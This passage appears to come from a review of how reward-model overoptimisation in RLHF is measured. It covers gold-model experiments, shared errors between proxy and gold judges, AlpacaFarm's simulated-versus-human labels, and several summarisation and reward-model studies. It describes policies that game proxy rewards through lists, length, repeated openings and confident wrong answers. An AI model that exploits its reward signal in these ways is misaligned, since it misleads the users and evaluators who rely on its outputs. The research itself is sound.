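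A gold-model experiment also connects the two models through training, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger T5 model instead judged policies whose reward models had learned from people. If the gold model overrates lists, its labels teach the proxy to do the same, and the gold model then doesn't penalise the policy for writing them. A gold-model experiment therefore probably understates overoptimisation more than one with a judge like the larger T5 model would.

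Training the gold and proxy models on different data doesn't fully prevent shared errors. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a policy with one reward model and evaluated it with another that had been trained on different comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the base models had seen the same pretraining text, so the measured gap between the two reward models' scores may have been too small. Gao and colleagues' concern about correlation between reward models also applies to their own set-up, because they built the gold model and all the proxies from GPT-3.

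### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Shared error could affect which of two methods appears better in Raychev and colleagues' October 2026 study. The researchers trained two kinds of proxy at each of five sizes, using the gold model's labels for pairs of human-written stories. Answer-only proxies learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the gold model's verdict, A or B. Reasoning proxies wrote out their thinking before giving a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded them when that verdict matched the gold model's.

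The researchers then used the proxies in an online version of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt and the proxy compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise, they used it to update the policy, which then wrote the next pair.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning proxies matched the gold labels more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, this training raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet in seven of eight settings, policies trained against answer-only proxies reached a higher peak gold rating. Five settings varied the proxy with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The table shows what happened when the policy varied and the proxy stayed at 4 billion parameters:

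| Policy size | Lead of answer-only proxies, Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead across the eight settings was 126 points, and five of the intervals lay entirely above zero. Each result comes from one training run, and the intervals do not include variation between runs. The seven wins are good evidence of a pattern under this gold model, but the individual leads could change considerably if someone repeated the training.

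Even among reasoning proxies, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. The 4-billion-parameter proxy agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

One explanation is that the reasoning proxies generalized less well to unfamiliar stories. Their training rewarded the final verdict regardless of the reasoning, so they could have learned arguments that worked for the human stories but failed elsewhere. The gold ratings of policies trained against them also fell further after the peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the answer-only proxies. In the run whose gold rating fell from 803 to 501, the reasoning proxy's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 over the same steps.

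The answer-only proxies may also have had an advantage because they resembled the gold model, which was an answer-only model from the same family, trained with the same kind of fine-tuning. If the gold model reverts to the preferences of the model it started from when stories are unfamiliar, as Raychev and colleagues hypothesise, the answer-only proxies may do the same. The two could then agree about late stories for reasons unrelated to human preferences, which would explain part of the measured advantage. The researchers have not tested this. The reasoning proxies' higher agreement on human stories doesn't rule it out, because the hypothesis concerns a different kind of story.

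An independent judge would help separate the two explanations. If reasoning proxies handle unfamiliar stories badly, people should also prefer the answer-only policies' stories. If the answer-only advantage comes from shared preferences, it should shrink or disappear under a judge that doesn't share those preferences. The study's second judge chose the answer-only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, but this result can't settle the question because the judge saw each pair in only one order and, as another answer-only Qwen3 model, might have shared some of the gold model's preferences.

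The policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line was an answer-only policy from the setting where the policy and the proxy each had 4 billion parameters. Its stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching reasoning policy. The second judge was instructed to consider originality, but it too saw only one pair at a time.

### Checks that vary the gold model

Researchers can test whether a result depends on the gold model by regrading or by replication. In regrading, they keep the trained policies and score those policies' responses with a different model. In replication, they start again with a new gold model, labels, proxies and policies.

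The earlier calculation shows why replication alone is not enough. Let gold models A and B each equal human value plus an independent error with a variance of 0.5, and let each proxy add its own error of the same size. The expected rises in gold score per unit of proxy score are:

| | Graded by A | Graded by B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on A's labels | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Proxy trained on B's labels | 0.50 | 0.75 |

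Replication gives 0.75 both times, so the two results agree even though each overstates the human gain by half. Regrading gives 0.50, which is correct here because the two gold models' errors are independent. If those errors had a covariance of 0.2, regrading would give 0.60, which is still too high but closer to the human gain than 0.75.

The second grader doesn't need to be very accurate. If its errors had a variance of 2, four times that of the original gold model, its average score would still rise by 0.50. With 1,000 independent responses, the standard error would be about 0.05. The grader does need to measure human value on the same scale, and researchers could calibrate it with a sample of human comparisons. For this purpose, a mediocre grader from an unrelated family can be more useful than an excellent one from the same family.

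Recent studies have made only limited use of these checks. Ackermann and colleagues' method again did better in a replication with GPT-4.1 nano, but a method that helped proxies copy any labeller's mistakes could pass the same test. Ono and colleagues used one gold model for smaller policies and another for larger ones, so a difference between their results could come from either the policy size or the gold model. Aouad and colleagues varied the proxy size, the label noise and the optimisation method but kept the same gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to a full regrading, using PaLM 2. They still found that ensembles helped, but their estimate of how much overoptimisation remained changed with the judge.

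Grading with several gold models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose four models each have an error variance of 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from errors they all share. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 0.2 + 0.3/4 = 0.275, and adding more such models would never bring it below 0.2. Researchers also have to align the scores before combining them. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if a constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, and that constant can differ between models, so the lowest or median score can be meaningless without a common zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this in training by adding a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. With gold models that are already trained, a researcher could score the same set of responses to a prompt with every model and subtract each model's average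 from its scores.

Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold model with its untuned parent on human stories and on early and late policy stories. This comparison needs a control, because the two models might agree more on the late pairs merely because those pairs are easier to judge, for example if one story is plainly broken. Comparing the gold model with an unrelated model as well would test this explanation. Suppose the gold model's agreement with its parent rose from 65% on human stories to 80% on late ones, while its agreement with the unrelated model rose only from 65% to 68%. The additional 12-point rise would suggest that the gold model was relying more on its parent's preferences. Running the same test on the proxies would show whether they were too.

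Reading the outputs can reveal errors that every available grader shares. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists by comparing the policy's replies with those that human raters had preferred and rejected. The policy's 50% share of lists was far outside the range of either group, a warning regardless of the scores. Researchers can track length, copying, missing numbers and repeated openings in the same way, and they should read responses to many prompts together, since some faults appear only across the whole set. To test a suspicious feature, they could rewrite some responses without it, keep the content the same, and check whether the gold and proxy scores both fall. If they do, both models reward the feature, and researchers can ask human raters whether they prefer it too.

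## Experiments that include human judgements

The most direct way to test whether results from simulated labels hold for human ones is to run the same experiment with both. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2023 to validate AlpacaFarm, their system for developing RLHF methods on cheap simulated labels. They trained models with several methods and judged them using simulated preferences, then repeated both steps with preferences from crowdworkers.

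AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators are prompted language models, not a gold reward model trained on human comparisons. The validation therefore doesn't cover AlpacaFarm's separate reward model, which Coste and colleagues later used as their gold model.

### The same methods with simulated and human labels

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations. This initial policy generated pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled the pairs.

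The simulated pool had 13 members: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of them asked for longer or shorter responses. For training, the researchers also replaced half the pool's labels with coin tosses, which has the same effect as reversing 25% of the labels and halves the cost.

They evaluated each policy by comparing its responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions. The pool, this time with none of its labels reversed, judged the policies trained in simulation, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels.

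The researchers gave 34 crowdworkers a qualification test and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own judgements. They later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may have been clicking at random, but removing people for disagreeing with a language model also makes the human labels more like the simulated ones.

The table gives win rates against Davinci003, each with a standard error of 1.7 or 1.8 percentage points. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response in each pair, without using a proxy reward model.

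| Policy | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Initial policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The paper's main result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. The paper describes comparing eleven systems but lists human win rates for ten, which are enough to reproduce the 0.98. The researchers did not train four of the ten, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, so for these only the judge differed between the two rankings. The differences in quality were also large enough for almost any judge to see. People preferred GPT-4's response to Davinci003's 69.8% of the time, and LLaMA's 6.5% of the time.

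Without those four systems, six remain and the correlation is 0.94. Two of the six learned only from demonstrations, so only four methods used preference labels. These methods ranked in the same order in simulation and with human raters, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That is good evidence, but some of the gaps between methods are small. In simulation, PPO led best-of-n by 1.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 if the two results are independent.

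The simulation was less accurate about the size of each method's effect. PPO improved on the initial policy by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people, but expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME made almost no difference in simulation and lost 6.4 points with people.

Dubois and colleagues left two other methods out of the human experiment because both had done badly during development. The experiment therefore can't show whether a method that does badly in simulation would work with human labels.

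### Label noise and the shape of the curve

The simulated pool agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of individual comparisons, and another person agreed with that majority on 66%. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. However, high agreement on individual labels didn't guarantee the right conclusion about methods.

Dubois and colleagues found that win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with human labels and with labels from a noisy pool of simulated annotators. They saw no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the evaluations. In that setup, best-of-1,024 sampling also beat PPO by a wide margin, whereas PPO did better with human labels and evaluations.

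AlpacaFarm tests the suspicion that GPT-4 is too consistent by measuring how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The paper calls this the annotator's variance.

| Source of labels | Variance | Did the win rate decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13, no reversed labels | 0.26 | No |
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13, 25% reversed | 0.43 | Yes |

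The order fits their explanation that inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy, which the policy then exploits. But the noisy pool's decline was not a prediction, because the researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% as the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. Reversed labels mattered more than the variety of prompts, since GPT-4's labels also led to a decline once a quarter were reversed.

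A rough calculation suggests that random errors don't fully explain the human result. Suppose that every annotator picks the better response with the same probability q on every pair, and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is then right with probability m = 3q² − 2q³, and

variance = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m.

The clean pool's variance of 0.26 implies a q of 0.80. Reversing 25% of the labels lowers q to 0.65, and the formula then gives a variance of 0.43, the value Dubois and colleagues measured. The human variance of 0.35 implies a q of 0.73, which corresponds to reversing only about 12% of the pool's labels. In simulation, best-of-n sampling did not overoptimise even with 17.5% of the labels reversed.

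If people differed from the pool only in making more random errors, their labels should not have produced a decline in best-of-n. They may also make systematic errors, or have tastes that are harder for a proxy to learn. The evidence for this is weak, because the calculation unrealistically treats every pair as equally difficult.

The decline in human win rate is also hard to measure precisely. For best-of-n, the paper reports a win rate of 51% with 16 samples and 50.7% with 1,024. If these are separate measurements, quality as judged by humans hardly changed between 1.8 and 5.9 nats of KL divergence.

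### Policies trained in simulation and judged by people

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge policies that had learned from simulated labels:

| Policy | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Initial policy | 44% |
| PPO, noisy pool | 43% |

According to the simulated judges, PPO on the pool's labels raised the win rate by about ten points, but human judges saw no improvement. The standard error on the human-judged change in win rate is about 2.5 points, so the human results are compatible with anything from a loss of six points to a gain of four, but not with a gain of ten.

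According to the researchers, a simulator that reproduces human inconsistency is better for studying methods, but a consistent one trains better policies. Noise in the training labels can explain why the policy turned out poorly, but not why the simulated judges rated it as improved, because no labels were reversed in the evaluation. The same judges also supplied the underlying preferences for training, so a likely reason is that training and evaluation shared their errors.

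Human and simulated annotators seemed to have similar tastes in style. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. But similar average preferences for length on ordinary responses didn't lead to similar lengths after training. The initial policy's responses averaged 278 characters. With simulated labels, PPO's responses averaged 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80. With human labels, they averaged 683 after 40 steps, 624 after 80 and 496 after 200.

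Giving more detail also gave the policies more opportunities to make mistakes. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on human labels called Bismarck a mayor, while the policy trained on simulated labels described a Roman conquest that renamed the city "Berlinium".

The best KL penalty for PPO didn't transfer well either. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They point out that the best value depends on the scale of the proxy's scores and on when training stops. Noisier labels shrink the scores, but in the rough calculation above, the log-odds of a correct label are 1.0 for people and 0.6 for the noisy pool. That would account for less than a twofold difference in the penalty, and the actual difference was tenfold. The number of training steps transferred better, with PPO peaking after 40 to 80 steps on both kinds of labels.

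### Why noise-free labels produced a decline elsewhere

Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimisation with deterministic labels, so label noise can't be necessary for it. Yet AlpacaFarm showed no decline without reversed labels. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Gao and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues, no reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 6B reward model | One GPT-4 prompt, or 13 prompts |
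| Proxy size | 3M to 3B | 7B |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 in the main experiment | 10,000 |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 60,000 (10 nats) | 1,024 (5.9 nats) |
| Measure of quality | Average gold score | Win rate |

The amount of data makes the conflict harder to explain. Gao and colleagues found that fewer comparisons led to more overoptimisation, so AlpacaFarm's proxy should have been easier to exploit. But its size should have made it harder to exploit, because larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell, and AlpacaFarm's was more than twice as large as the largest in the original experiment.

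The range of optimisation may matter just as much. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats. A researcher who stopped at n = 1,024 would see the score only rise, missing the peak and the fall of about 7% from it by n = 60,000.

Coste and colleagues' results favour the range of KL divergence tested over proxy size as an explanation. They used small proxies, but with clean labels they still had difficulty finding overoptimisation up to 8.4 nats. Random label errors could make the proxy less accurate and so cause the gold reward to peak at a lower KL divergence, which would reconcile all three studies.

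The measure of quality could also contribute. If one response in twenty drops from a gold score of 1 to −9, the average falls by half a point, but the win rate can fall by at most five percentage points. An average gold score can therefore show a decline that barely changes the win rate.

GPT-4's preferences may simply have been easier for the proxy to learn. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a consistent annotator is easy to imitate, but consistency alone isn't a sufficient explanation, since the original gold model was perfectly consistent. These explanations are all hypotheses. To tell them apart, researchers would have to use clean labels from both kinds of labeller, train proxies of several sizes on each, and optimise against all of them over the same range.

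### People judging increasingly optimised summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that people's ratings of summaries rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They trained the policies with PPO against a single 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 human comparisons, and varied the KL penalty. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the initial policy, while the final policies reported in the paper stopped at 14 and 18 nats.

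People supplied both the preference labels and the evaluations, so the decline is direct evidence that overoptimisation occurs with human preferences. It can't confirm the later findings about proxy size because the experiment used only one proxy reward model.

A second experiment gives some evidence on proxy quality. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries (a KL divergence of 6.6 nats), selecting the best with either learned reward models or ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. People then judged the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. This agrees with the gold-model finding that a better proxy allows more optimisation, although ROUGE is a much cruder measure than even a small reward model.

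They also report that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same relationship with a gold model. The earlier paper doesn't include the data, so readers can't check whether PPO also reached a higher peak than best-of-n when people judged quality, as it did with the gold model.

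Agreement rates from the same project show how well a reward model tracks people as the text changes. The table covers pairs of summaries from the same policy, with standard errors in percentage points:

| Source of summaries | Two labellers agree | 6.7B reward model agrees with a labeller | ROUGE agrees with a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B policy before RLHF | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
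| 6.7B policy after RLHF | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

The reward model became less accurate after RLHF, but people also agreed less with each other, perhaps because the optimised summaries were closer in quality. The model still matched a labeller about as often as another labeller did. This is mildly encouraging for gold models, although the policy had moved only 14 nats and the estimate of labeller agreement after RLHF is imprecise. It doesn't show that a reward model would remain reliable at 250 nats.

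### Training on one half of the human data and testing on the other

Anthropic researchers tried a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimised policies against the "train" models and scored the responses with the "test" models. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

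The two scores agreed closely at first, but the test model's score later fell below the other. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about size using a gold model.

One advantage of the split design over a gold-model experiment is that both reward models are trained on human judgements, so the train model doesn't copy the test model's mistakes. When the models are the same size, the gap between their scores mostly reflects errors specific to the comparisons each was trained on. But the two models can still share errors, which is why Bai and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

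One of their examples shows what such an error might look like. Someone asks how the US presidential election works. One answer is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation that wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The researchers had written both answers and considered the honest one better, but their reward models strongly preferred the other. Researchers using a test model with the same weakness would not see from its scores that a policy had learned to bluff.

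Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. They report significant robustness failures when optimisation pushed the scores much higher.

Some of the researchers' early policies answered almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Stopping training earlier might have reduced the over-optimisation for harmlessness but left helpfulness even less optimised, so no single KL divergence would have suited both harmlessness and helpfulness prompts.

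### Human votes on the trained policies

Gold-model experiments had suggested that a proxy reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this relationship using human votes. They trained a base language model with different reward models, entered the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena, and compared the votes with the reward models' results on a range of tests.

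Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated with worse performance after RLHF. This supports the warning against choosing a proxy by accuracy alone, but accuracy was measured differently here. RewardBench uses curated pairs, some deliberately difficult, while the gold-model studies mostly used held-out comparisons like those in training. The researchers could run RLHF with only a selection of reward models because each policy needs a full training run.

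Frick and colleagues also tested overoptimisation on tasks where a program can check the answer. They drew 32 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose among them. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many of the reward models were overoptimised as the number of samples grew. Best-of-32 is only 2.5 nats from the initial policy, so performance can start to decline very early when a reward model is poorly suited to the task.

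Length may be part of the cause. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel picked the correct program over an incorrect one only 31% of the time. If it favours the longer answer, as its name suggests, then the longer program was usually the incorrect one. Two trained reward models also did worse than chance, at 44% and 49%.

The researchers say that best-of-32 sampling produces a KL divergence very similar to that of PPO. This isn't true of all PPO runs, since Stiennon and colleagues' final runs ended at KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats. Best-of-32 results may therefore miss failures that appear only after longer training.

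### What each study tests

The table sets these studies against the five kinds of claim, from the least demanding to the most.

| Study | A decline exists | A factor helps or harms | One option beats another | Shape of the curve | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Yes, with people | Label noise, in simulation only | Four methods, with simulated and human labels | Rise and fall only | PPO steps were similar, KL penalties were not |
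| Stiennon and colleagues | Yes, with people | Learned proxies against ROUGE | Best-of-n and PPO, at equal reward | One human curve, with no gold curve beside it | Not tested |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, with a second reward model | Reward model size, without human verdicts | Not tested | Proxy score roughly linear in d | Not tested, but differed by type of prompt |
| Frick and colleagues | Yes, with program tests | Not tested | Reward models, by human votes | Not tested | Not tested |

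None of these studies uses human ratings to check the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted or the formulas' predictions of where the gold score peaks. To do so, researchers would have to run one experiment with a gold model and one with human raters, using the same proxy sizes, data and optimisation range in both.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated a gold-model finding with people both providing the preference labels and judging the results. When Raychev, Ackermann and their colleagues added a second judge or labeller, they used another language model. Driss and colleagues used human votes only to train and test reward models. Researchers still depend on AlpacaFarm, a 2023 study of four methods and a 7-billion-parameter policy, for a comparison of simulated and human labels across whole training methods.
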